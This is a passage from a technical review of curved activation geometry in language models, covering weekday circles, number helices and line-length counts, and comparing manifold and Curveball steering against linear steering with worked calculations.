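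$$h(a) = C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big)^{\!\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Here a is the number and C is a fitted matrix. As a grows, the activation moves steadily along a line while it turns around several circles with different periods. The circle of period 10 encodes the last digit, and the component of period 2 encodes whether the number is even.

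They tested for a causal effect on sums of two numbers below 100. They ran the model with a wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the point on the helix for the correct number, and measured how much the logit (the model's raw score) of the correct answer rose. At the best layer in GPT-J, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activation. It rose by 6.13 when they used the first nine principal components of the real activation, and by 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility cannot explain the result.

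The helix does not capture everything the model encodes about numbers. The principal components did better than the helix on integer division (5.24 against 4.55), multiplication by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16), and solving x − a = 0 (4.77 against 4.56). When Feucht and colleagues used similar circles to steer Llama's calendar sums, they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius. This suggests to them that the circles alone may not fully override the later computation.

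### Counting the characters on a line

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line will end, even though its input is tokens, not characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of its variance.

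Removing the leading components of this curve greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. For a finer test, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and changed the count that the model perceived. If μ_c is the average activation at count c, the edit was

$$y = x + \mu_c - \mu_{42},$$

applied at three early layers and at the last two tokens. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model started a new line. It looks like ordinary steering by a difference of means, except that the vector depends on the starting count as well as the intended one.

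A linear probe can predict the character count from layer-1 activations with an R² of 0.985. This result is consistent with a curve as well as a straight line, because a curve can twist through several dimensions while advancing steadily along one of them. The curve's exact form is less certain. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an idealised helix fits character counts from 20 to 300 with an R² of only 0.18. After fine-tuning to match that helix, a model's line-breaking error averaged 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after fine-tuning on the task itself.

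### Why a concept would bend

One reason for the curvature is that later layers read activations mostly through linear maps. If the counts lay on a straight line, every linear readout would rise or fall steadily with the count, so none could peak at an intermediate count such as 42. On a circle, a readout can peak at any chosen point, because it varies as the cosine of the angle from that point. Modell and colleagues generalise this argument by showing that p + 2 dimensions are enough to build a path on a sphere that makes every polynomial up to degree p linearly readable.

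A model could instead give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, but this would use 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues regard the rippled curve as a compromise that uses few dimensions and still keeps the counts distinguishable. The compromise causes some confusion between counts, so a probe trained to detect one count also responds weakly to counts some distance away on either side.

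Another explanation starts from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, note that how often two month names occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart the months are. January and February appear together more often than January and August. Write P_i for the frequency of word i and P_ij for the frequency with which words i and j occur together. Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries are approximately

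$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

If M_ij depends only on the interval between months i and j, and the calendar wraps around, each row of the matrix is a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are always sines and cosines. With positions x running from −1 to 1 over the year, the month embeddings are therefore

$$w(x) \propto \big(a_1\cos\pi x,\ a_1\sin\pi x,\ a_2\cos 2\pi x,\ a_2\sin 2\pi x,\ \ldots\big).$$

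This is the toy curve γ again, except that each pair of coordinates has its own amplitude. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, at a rate set by σ, then for many evenly spaced words the amplitudes approach

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}}.$$

The first pair forms the large circle, and the smaller later pairs add ripples. In this limit, the first circle contains at most 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out at least 39%. Modell and colleagues see these ripples in Mistral's weekday and month loops, which rise and fall along a third component that the original two-dimensional plots left out.

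Karkada and colleagues proved the result for word embeddings, but its match with large language models is empirical. Even after they deleted every sentence containing two month names, the months still formed a circle at moderate embedding sizes, because many other words also vary with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects.

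Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show why such a circle might help a model that has fewer dimensions than features. They trained a small autoencoder to record which of 10,000 words occurred in a passage, using far fewer dimensions than words. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December", so the presence of one word helped the network reconstruct the other. In a simplified version with twelve features, the features formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and perpendicular directions when it had twelve.

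Prieto and colleagues contrast these circles with the ones that small networks learn for modular addition. No two numbers are correlated in that training data, so the network must build the circle for the calculation. Accuracy was 94% when they kept only the relevant sines and cosines, and fell to 3% when they removed them. Editing an activation by moving it around a circle should change a calculation only if the model calculates with that circle, and a plot of the activations cannot show whether it does.

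### When cosine similarity measures distance along a curve

Modell and colleagues have a theorem about what distances along such a curve mean. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days separating them. They assume that every value z has its own vector φ(z) of length 1, which changes continuously with z. They also assume that, for values close to each other, cosine similarity is a smooth function of their distance alone, and falls as the distance grows:

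$$\varphi(z)^\top\varphi(z') = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0.$$

Because both vectors have length 1, g(0) is 1, and the squared straight-line distance between nearby vectors is

$$\|\varphi(z)-\varphi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

A small change in the concept therefore moves the vector by a proportional amount, with the same constant everywhere. Divide any path into many short steps and add them up, and the whole path scales by that constant:

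$$\text{length along the curve} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;\times\;\text{length in the concept}.$$

The shortest route along the curve between two dates corresponds to the shortest route through the calendar. Researchers can measure its length using cosine similarities between neighbouring points. The similarity between two distant points may not reflect their distance along the curve, because the curve can bend back towards itself.

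To test this, Modell and colleagues linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. For dates of the year, these lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. The evidence for colours was weaker. The vectors for both dates and colours came from an OpenAI text-embedding model. Only the test on years used the activations of a language model, GPT-2. Distances along the curve for years had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, but did not match the number of years. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

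The theorem depends heavily on choosing the right distance for the concept, and Modell and colleagues choose it by hand. Any smooth curve with two ends will fit perfectly if its points can be relabeled by their distance along the curve from one end. The good fit for years therefore supports the logarithmic scale more than the theorem's assumptions. If the scale is right, even an edit that follows the curve must move a different distance to get from 1999 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1901.

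### Curves inside linear subspaces

Researchers can still write an activation as a sum of separate features when some of those features are curved. Under the extended linear hypothesis, which Modell and colleagues adapted from Engels and colleagues, each feature has its own subspace, and the feature's value can trace a curve inside it. For weekdays, that curve is a circle in a plane, and the curvature comes only from how the day determines the position within the plane. If the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, as Engels and colleagues propose, a model could contain thousands of curved features, and researchers could still edit one with little effect on the rest.

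The weekday circle could be one feature or seven, depending on what counts as a feature. If nothing lies between the seven points, each day could be a separate feature ("is Monday", "is Tuesday") with its own direction, and the seven directions happen to form a circle. The edit from Friday to Saturday is the same under both descriptions. They differ on whether a position halfway between the two days means anything, and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that it does not.

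Researchers do not know how many concepts have curved representations. Most known examples have an obvious order or cycle, and researchers chose most of them because they expected to find a shape. Engels and colleagues searched more broadly, through 1,000 groups of autoencoder directions in GPT-2. The three calendar groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th by a measure of how hard it is to split a group into simpler features, but they found few other interpretable groups. They could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or are missed by their method. The behaviours people most often want to steer, such as refusal and honesty, have no obvious order or cycle to suggest what curve to look for, so results for weekdays are weak evidence about the shape of refusal.

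### Adding the step from Monday to Tuesday

Where a concept does lie on a circle, it is easy to calculate how badly a fixed vector transfers. Put the seven weekdays at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is

$$s = \big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{7} - 1,\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi}{7}\big) \approx (-0.377,\ 0.782).$$

Friday lies at about (−0.901, −0.434), so adding s gives (−1.277, 0.348). This point is 0.39 from Thursday, the nearest day, and 1.69 from Saturday, the intended day. The vector s runs parallel to the circle at the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday. Friday is exactly opposite that midpoint, so s points backwards along the circle there.

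The table gives the result for each starting day. The last column is the cosine between s and the circle's forward direction at that day.

| Start | Intended day | Nearest day after adding s | Cosine with forward direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | 0.90 |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | Wednesday | 0.90 |
| Wednesday | Thursday | Wednesday | 0.22 |
| Thursday | Friday | Thursday | −0.62 |
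| Friday | Saturday | Thursday | −1.00 |
| Saturday | Sunday | Friday | −0.62 |
| Sunday | Monday | Monday | 0.22 |

Adding the vector gives the right day for three of the seven starting days, leaves the nearest day unchanged for two, and shifts the other two backwards. Restoring the norm does not help, since the edited Friday still points closest to Thursday, and reducing the strength only makes the step in the wrong direction smaller. Rotating the activation within the plane by a seventh of a turn works for every day, as does choosing a different vector for each starting day, which Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts.

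On the number helix, one vector can be right in some components and wrong in others. For example, an edit might add the change from 5 to 7 to the activation for 10, with the aim of producing 12. The linear component correctly rises by 2. The components of period 2 and period 5 also change correctly, because adding 2 never changes whether a number is even, and 5 and 10 are at the same point on the circle of period 5. On the circle of period 100, the change is only 18 degrees off, but on the circle of period 10, it is exactly the opposite of the right one. The edited activation would therefore encode the approximate size of 12 but the wrong last digit.

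For weekdays, changing the sentence seems to do less damage than changing the starting day. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the excerpt shifted the activations for all seven days together and somewhat changed the size of the circle they form, but hardly rotated it. Neighbouring days are about 0.90 of the circle's radius apart. Activations for the same day were scattered over about 0.65 of the radius, which fell to 0.23 after subtracting each excerpt's common shift.

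If a sentence shifts all seven days by the same amount, the shift cancels when one day's position is subtracted from another's. The vector from Monday to Tuesday should therefore be roughly right in most sentences about Monday, but it should still point backwards in sentences about Friday. Patching in Tuesday's position from another sentence works from any starting day, but it also brings in that sentence's shift, which can be nearly as large as the gap between two days.

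## Steering along a curve instead of a straight line

A single vector fails on the weekday circle. A researcher can use a separate vector for each starting day, but this becomes clumsy for concepts with many values. It also doesn't show how to make a partial edit, such as moving an answer only some of the way from Tuesday to Friday. Several methods from 2026 instead fit a curve to the activations and move along it. Their advantage over a straight line depends on how much the curve bends over the length of the edit.

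### Fitting the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested *manifold steering* in Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on every question in the task and record the residual-stream activation at the last token, at layer 28 of 32.
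2. Reduce the activations to their 64 leading principal components.
3. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
4. Fit a cubic spline through the averages. This is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and it passes exactly through every average.
5. Choose a point on the curve between the starting value and the intended one, and put its 64 components in place of the activation's own.

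Every point on the spline has a coordinate u. For letters and ages, u is the position in the sequence. For weekdays and months, it is the angle in the plane of the first two principal components. If s(u) is the point with coordinate u, and c_a and c_b are the averages for the two values, the straight path and the curved path are

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,c_a + t\,c_b, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_a + t\,u_b\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

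Both versions replace the activation instead of adding to it, so they are closer to patching than to ordinary steering. They also start and end at the same averages, so a complete change from Tuesday to Friday is nearly the same edit on either path. The choice of path matters only for the points in between, but researchers usually tune the strength of an edit and stop well short of a full replacement.

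Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each path, made the edit on 16 prompts and averaged the output probabilities. Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, words unrelated to the concept together received more probability than any single value of the concept.

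### Why a straight path skips days

On a circle of radius 1, a step through an angle θ has an arc of length θ and a chord of length 2 sin(θ/2). The midpoint of the chord lies at a distance of cos(θ/2) from the centre. With seven evenly spaced weekdays, this gives:

| Step | Arc | Chord | Extra length of arc | Chord's midpoint, as share of radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.90 | 0.87 | 3% | 90% |
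| Two days | 1.80 | 1.56 | 15% | 62% |
| Three days | 2.69 | 1.95 | 38% | 22% |

A straight edit from Monday to Tuesday stays close to the circle, but one from Monday to Thursday passes near the centre. Tuesday and then Wednesday are still the nearest days along the way, but for only 29% of the straight path, compared with two-thirds of the arc. The signal is also weaker near the centre, so a linear readout that gives a day a 5-logit lead on the circle would give it a lead of only about 1.1 at the midpoint.

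A plain circle would therefore produce a rushed transition, but the ripples described in the previous section can turn it into a jump. Suppose the weekdays also lie on a second circle, at right angles to the first, on which each day's angle doubles. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday then falls on the side of the second circle opposite where a point between Tuesday and Wednesday should be. If the second circle's radius is more than about a third of the first's, the midpoint is closer to Monday and Thursday than to the days between them. Karkada and colleagues' formula for many evenly spaced words gives a ratio of at least one half. If the activations at layer 28 have ripples of that size, a straight path should skip the middle days.

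### How natural the outputs are

Wurgaft and colleagues wanted to know whether edited outputs resemble those the model produces without an edit. They recorded the model's probabilities for each possible answer, plus one category for all other words, and averaged them over questions with the same answer. Then they fitted a second spline through the square roots of these averages. Taking square roots makes ordinary distance a sensible measure of how much two distributions differ, known as the *Hellinger distance*:

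$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\big\|.$$

Without steering, they first checked whether distances between activations match distances along this output curve. Then they steered and measured how far each output p lay from the nearest point q on the curve, as −log Σ√(p_i q_i). They added up these distances over the 50 points of a path and called the total the path's *energy*, which is lower when the outputs are more natural.

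| Task | Prompts | Correlation with output distances, curve / straight | Energy, curve / straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

The correlations of 0.999 show little beyond the fact that both curves pass through the ages in the same order, which the fitting procedure guarantees. Distances along a curve add up, so the distance from age 20 to age 50 is the sum of 30 small steps on both curves. Even if step lengths varied independently by 30% on the two curves, the correlation across 91 ages would still be about 0.99. The low values for straight-line distances are more informative because they show that the curves for months and ages bend a great deal over long distances.

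In a video model that predicts a car's position, the correlations were 0.99 for steering along the curve and 0.06 for steering along straight lines. But Wurgaft and colleagues calculated this model's position probabilities from the activation's distances to points on the same fitted curve, which makes a high correlation along the curve more likely. The frames the model generated are better evidence. The car moved smoothly when steering followed the curve, but was blurred partway through when steering followed a straight line.

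The energies come from steering, and the straight path's energy is 2.6 to 3.0 times the curve's in all four tasks. Dividing the energies by 50 and converting them back to the overlap Σ√(p_i q_i), which is 1 for identical distributions, gives an average overlap for weekdays of about 98% on the straight path and 99% on the curve. For ages, it is 76% and 90%. Steering along the straight path therefore does much more damage for ages than for weekdays, although the energy ratios are similar. The energy also doesn't measure order. An output that jumps from Monday to Thursday can stay close to the output curve almost throughout, which may be why the straight path for weekdays has such low energy despite skipping days.

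The curved edit replaces only the 64 components and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight edit replaces the whole activation. This difference could have made the comparison unfair, but it explains little of the result. The activations of the 49 weekday prompts differ in at most 48 dimensions, and those of the 48 letter prompts in at most 47. In these two tasks, the 64 components therefore contain everything that distinguishes one prompt from another, and both edits replace the same information. The ratios in these tasks are 2.7 and 2.9, about the same as in the other tasks.

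A more serious limitation is that the curved path from Tuesday to Friday passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday. These are averages of real activations, so their natural outputs are not surprising. A simpler edit could connect the same averages with short straight segments, which on the weekday circle stay above 90% of the radius. Wurgaft and colleagues compare the spline with one long straight line, not with these segments. Their results support going through the intermediate values in order, but do not show that the curve between neighbouring values matters. Gupta and colleagues found that natural weekday activations leave the gaps between days empty, which suggests that the curve may not matter, at least for weekdays.

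The method also works with two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a 2,048-word random walk over it. The model's activations came to reflect the grid, and by fitting a surface to them, the researchers could change the row while leaving the column almost unchanged, or the reverse. The model could not have learned this grid in training, so curved representations can also form within a single prompt. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, weekday sums with bigger numbers made the model less certain, and the average activations formed a stack of circles, one for each range of numbers. Moving around a circle went through the days in order and kept uncertainty roughly at that circle's level.

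### Choosing the path from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 distributions along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from the straight line between the two averages and could change only the first 32 principal components. If the shape of the activation curve did not affect the outputs, there would be no reason to expect the solutions to bend towards it.

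The searched paths did bend towards the curved path. An R² of 1 would mean that they lay exactly on it. They scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24 for the straight lines. The score leaves out movement at right angles to the directions in which the curved path extends, so agreement across all directions is probably lower.

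For three of the tasks, the researchers also penalised solutions whose norms differed from those of the averages, to keep the search away from what they call a high-norm shortcut. This suggests that activations far from the natural ones can also produce natural outputs, so following the curve may be a reliable way to get such outputs but is not the only one.

A general way to compare these edits is to ask what each one counts as the shortest path. A *metric* G assigns a length to every small step, and the length of a whole path is

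$$L_G(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^\top\, G(\pi(t))\; \dot\pi(t)}\;dt.$$

If G is the identity matrix everywhere, the shortest path is a straight line. A researcher can instead choose a G that makes distances longer where natural activations are rare. Suppose G multiplies distances by c in the empty interior of the weekday circle and leaves distances along the circle unchanged. The arc is then the shorter path from Monday to Thursday if c is greater than 1.38, and from Monday to Tuesday if c is greater than 1.03. Wurgaft and colleagues describe manifold steering as following a metric of this kind, though in practice they move along the spline.

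A *pullback metric* measures a step by how much it changes the output. If F maps activations to outputs, J is its matrix of derivatives and g is a metric on the outputs, then

$$G(x) = J(x)^\top\, g\, J(x) + \varepsilon I.$$

At the last layer, this has an explicit form. Mabrok derives it for outputs that depend on the activation through a linear map W followed by softmax:

$$G(x) = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W,$$

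where p contains the probabilities of all words in the vocabulary. For a small step δ, half of δᵀGδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new outputs, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. With only two possible words, G reduces to p(1 − p) times a fixed matrix. A step that counts as length 1 when both words have a probability of 50% counts as only 0.2 when one of them has 99%, because the same change in logits then barely affects the probabilities.

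This metric is appealing for editing because the goal is to change outputs, but it leaves most of the path undetermined. For weekdays, the output has eight categories whose probabilities sum to 1, so at most seven directions at any point affect it. Steps in the other 4,089 directions have no length apart from the small term ε. An optimiser can therefore move far in these directions while adding almost nothing to the path's length, and its solution depends on where it started and on any added penalty. A spline doesn't have this problem, because the recorded activations fix its position in every dimension.

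### A model's beliefs about a normal distribution

Weekdays have gaps between them, so they are a poor test of continuous movement. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a more nearly continuous quantity, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the true distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations traced a smooth, strongly curved path.

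Another experiment tested two ways to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The straight-line edit added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. This moved the mean as intended but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving along a spline through the averages shifted the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100.

Curvature alone does not explain this. At the last layer, and leaving aside normalisation, the midpoint of two activations produces the geometric mean of their two output distributions. For exact normal distributions, that is

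$$\sqrt{p_{300}(n)\,p_{700}(n)} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(n-300)^2 + (n-700)^2}{4\cdot 100^2}\right) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(n-500)^2}{2\cdot 100^2}\right),$$

which has the right mean and exactly the right spread. Normalisation would, if anything, narrow the result, because it lengthens a midpoint that is shorter than its two endpoints.

A more likely cause is that the model's predictions are not exactly normal in the tails. The number 300 is four standard deviations from a mean of 700, so a normal distribution gives it only 0.03% of the peak probability. If the model gave it 0.5% instead, a plot of the predictions would look almost the same. But at the midpoint of the straight edit, 300 would be 52% as likely as 500, instead of 14%. The spline avoids this problem because it uses activations from prompts whose mean was 500.

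The model also makes wide predictions without being edited. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. During this adjustment, the model's own activations therefore depart from the curve for a standard deviation of 100. Whether an edited activation counts as natural depends on which prompts the researcher used to fit the curve.

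The mean and the standard deviation are also hard to edit separately. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then added the two changes to predict the activations for other combinations, but the predictions did not match the real average activations. A curve for the mean that works at a standard deviation of 100 may therefore not work at 200, and editing both would require fitting a surface to examples across the whole range.

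Another version used the weights of linear probes trained to recognise each mean. A straight step between the weights for means of 300 and 700 again pushed the predictions away from the intended distribution. Interpolating smoothly through the weights for the intermediate means kept the spread about right, but only for means between 300 and 500.

### Curveball steering

Manifold steering needs labelled examples at many points along a concept. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) needs only the usual two sets of examples, with and without a behaviour. It adds a fixed vector in a larger space, where straight lines correspond to curves in activation space.

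The larger space comes from *polynomial kernel PCA*. Ordinary principal component analysis uses only the entries of an activation themselves, while the polynomial version also considers products of entries. For degree 2, the comparison between two activations x and y is

$$k(x,y) = (x^\top y + 1)^2,$$

which equals an ordinary dot product between two much longer vectors. Each of these contains a constant, all the original entries and all products of pairs of entries, up to fixed factors. An activation with 2,048 entries would become a vector with about 2.1 million, but the formula gives the dot product without writing any of them down. Raval and colleagues use degree 2 or 3 and keep about 20 components.

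Let φ(x) be the position of an activation in these 20 components. The researchers compute the average position of each set of examples and scale the difference to length 1, which gives a direction z. The edit for each new token is

$$y = x + \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha z\big) - \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)\big).$$

The step αz is the same for every token, but the vector it adds to the activation depends on x. The inverse φ⁻¹ can only be approximate, because most points in the larger space do not correspond to any activation. One approximation takes a weighted average of the training activations whose positions are closest, and another fits a regression. Subtracting φ⁻¹(φ(x)) keeps the parts of the activation outside the 20 components unchanged and ensures that nothing changes when α is zero.

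The tests used two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four behaviours, the researchers measured the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matched the behaviour. For four traits of free text, another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the table gives the increase in that score.

| Concept | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball |
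|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |

Curveball beats linear steering in seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions. On free text, it wins three, loses four and ties one. In Llama's free text, it loses on three of the four traits, and its effect on rudeness is less than a third of the linear vector's. Raval and colleagues describe Curveball as consistently better than linear steering, but this holds only for the multiple-choice questions.

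Some of the gains may also come from the size of the edits. The strength α measures distance in activation space for the linear method and in the 20 kernel components for Curveball, so the same α can produce edits of different sizes. In Phi, linear steering moved the multiple-choice answers by less than 3 points but raised the trait scores by 61 to 90. It can therefore have a large effect in that model, and the vectors for the multiple-choice behaviours may have been too short. As with Huang and colleagues' projected vectors, a comparison that matched the average size of the edits would be more convincing.

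The most useful part of the analysis may be a way to predict when Curveball will help. For each concept, Raval and colleagues correlated the length of Curveball's step at an activation with that activation's distance from its matched positive example. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, the three behaviours on which Curveball won in Llama. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, where Curveball lost, and between 0 and 0.14 for the four traits, where it mostly lost. Eight concepts are too few to establish a rule, but the check is easy to run because it needs no generated text.

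They also tested both methods on artificial data, with two groups of points on a sphere. In 73% of conditions, Curveball came about as close to the target group as the straight-line method, or closer. On the most sharply curved spheres, it strayed about a third as far from the data as the straight-line method did. But the sphere's radius ranged from 100 down to 0.5 before the points were mapped into 512 dimensions, while the steering strengths ranged from 0 to 20 for every sphere. The more curved spheres were smaller, so the same step was much larger relative to the sphere. The experiment confirms that long straight steps leave a curved set, but it doesn't show that real activations curve enough for this to matter.

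### Tiny curvature and large distortion

Two 2026 measurements of how curved activations are appear to conflict. Mabrok reports curvature values of the order of 0.00001 and concludes that activations are nearly flat in small neighbourhoods. Raval and colleagues report that distances along the set of activations are often much greater than straight-line distances. If Mabrok's result applied at the scale of an edit, fitting a curve would be wasted effort.

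Mabrok's figure is not a curvature in the usual sense of one divided by a radius. For each activation, he takes its nearest neighbours, finds the few directions in which they vary most, and calculates the share of their variance that lies outside these directions. This share depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. For points spread evenly over a short arc that extends by an angle θ on either side of its centre, it is about

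$$\frac{\theta^2}{15}.$$

On the weekday circle, a straight line misses 0.00002 of the variance along an arc that extends 1 degree to either side of a point, and about 5% if the arc extends to the next day on either side. A value of 0.00001 is therefore compatible with a curve that goes full circle over the length of an edit.

Small neighbourhoods probably don't explain Mabrok's value, though. He used about 1,800 activations per layer and estimated that they have around 20 intrinsic dimensions. If 1,800 points fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the one nearest the centre is typically two-thirds of the way to the edge, so even the closest neighbours are far apart. A few directions with very large variance could also produce a tiny share. If the neighbours spread over 100 units in one direction and bend by 0.3 in another, the share is 0.000009, even though that bend could strongly affect later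 layers. Mabrok's figure is therefore weak evidence that activations are flat over the distances that edits cover.

Raval and colleagues' measurement has a different problem. They trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation to a short code z and then reconstruct it. If f is the part that reconstructs activations from codes and J is its matrix of derivatives, then JᵀJ is a pullback metric on the codes. It gives every step between codes the length of the corresponding step between activations. The researchers then found the shortest path between 500 random pairs of codes for each of four concepts and calculated

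$$R = \frac{\text{length of the shortest path under } J^\top J}{\|z_1 - z_2\|}.$$

They treat a value of R well above 1 as evidence of curvature, but R divides a length in activation space by a distance between codes, so it also depends on scale. If the autoencoder multiplied every code by 10 and placed it on a flat sheet, R would be 10 for every pair. Training pushes the codes towards a standard size, whereas the size of activations differs between models and layers, so R can exceed 1 without any curvature. Differences in R between concepts could also be differences in scale. Dividing instead by the straight-line distance between the two reconstructed activations, ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, would solve this problem.

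The metric is also larger where the autoencoders disagree, which tends to happen where examples are few. This helps keep the shortest paths near the data, but it means gaps in the sample can also increase R.

The effect of curvature on an edit depends on how much longer the arc is than the chord over the distance the edit covers. On a circle, the ratio of arc to chord is about 1 + θ²/24 for small angles, where θ is the angle the edit spans, so halving the step cuts the arc's extra length, as a proportion of the chord, to a quarter. Linear steering can therefore work well at low strength but fail at high strength on the same curve, or work for neighbouring months but fail for opposite ones. A single curvature value for a whole layer cannot capture this, because the effect depends on the concept and the size of the change.

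### What it costs to follow a curve

Manifold steering requires a concept with known values, an order for those values and a set of prompts for each value. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order for letters, ages and grid positions. For weekdays and months, they read the order from the first two principal components, which works only if the average activations form a clear loop in those components. Each new model, layer or concept requires a new curve, while a difference of means requires only two sets of examples.

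The curve may also depend on the wording of the task. All the weekday questions shared one template, and the 16 test prompts came from the same small set used to compute the averages, so the experiment does not test whether a curve fitted to calendar sums would work in a news report or a conversation. The experiment also edits the last token at layer 28, when the model has nearly finished computing the answer. Changing the day at that point is much easier than changing an intermediate result that many later layers still have to process.

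Curveball doesn't need ordered labels, but Raval and colleagues generated thousands of contrasting examples for each concept. The method has to store the activations from these examples and compare every new token's activation with them. For humour, that means 9,628 activations with 2,048 entries each, or about 20 million multiplications per token before the inverse step. A model with a billion parameters does roughly a billion multiplications per token, so the comparison alone adds only about 2%, though this is far more computation than adding one vector.

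There is little evidence on whether steering along a curve works for open-ended behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues measured only the next word, in tasks where the possible answers are the values of the concept. They report no results for refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, and they leave open whether a curve is the right way to describe such behaviours. Sarfati and colleagues worked only with lists of numbers. Among these papers, only Curveball directly compares curved and linear steering on free text, and the linear vector did better on four of the eight tests.

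## Regions that pull activations back

A curve fitted to natural activations gives a target for an edit, but later layers still process the edited activation. Several research groups have found that these layers often move different activations towards a smaller number of typical ones. A region of activation space can then act as a *basin*, meaning that later layers bring any activation that starts inside it close to the same place. On this view, an edit works if it moves the activation into the right basin, and the exact position within the basin matters less.

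An invented example shows how this affects editing. Let u be an activation's position on the line through two natural activations, at −1 and 1, and suppose that every layer replaces u with 1.2u − 0.2u³, which leaves the two natural activations unchanged. If an edit moves the first one by 0.2 toward the second, ten layers bring it back to −0.998, which undoes 99% of the edit. An edit of 0.8 ends up at −0.82, still near the first natural activation, but an edit of 1.2, which is 50% longer, ends up at 0.82, near the second.

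### Activation plateaus

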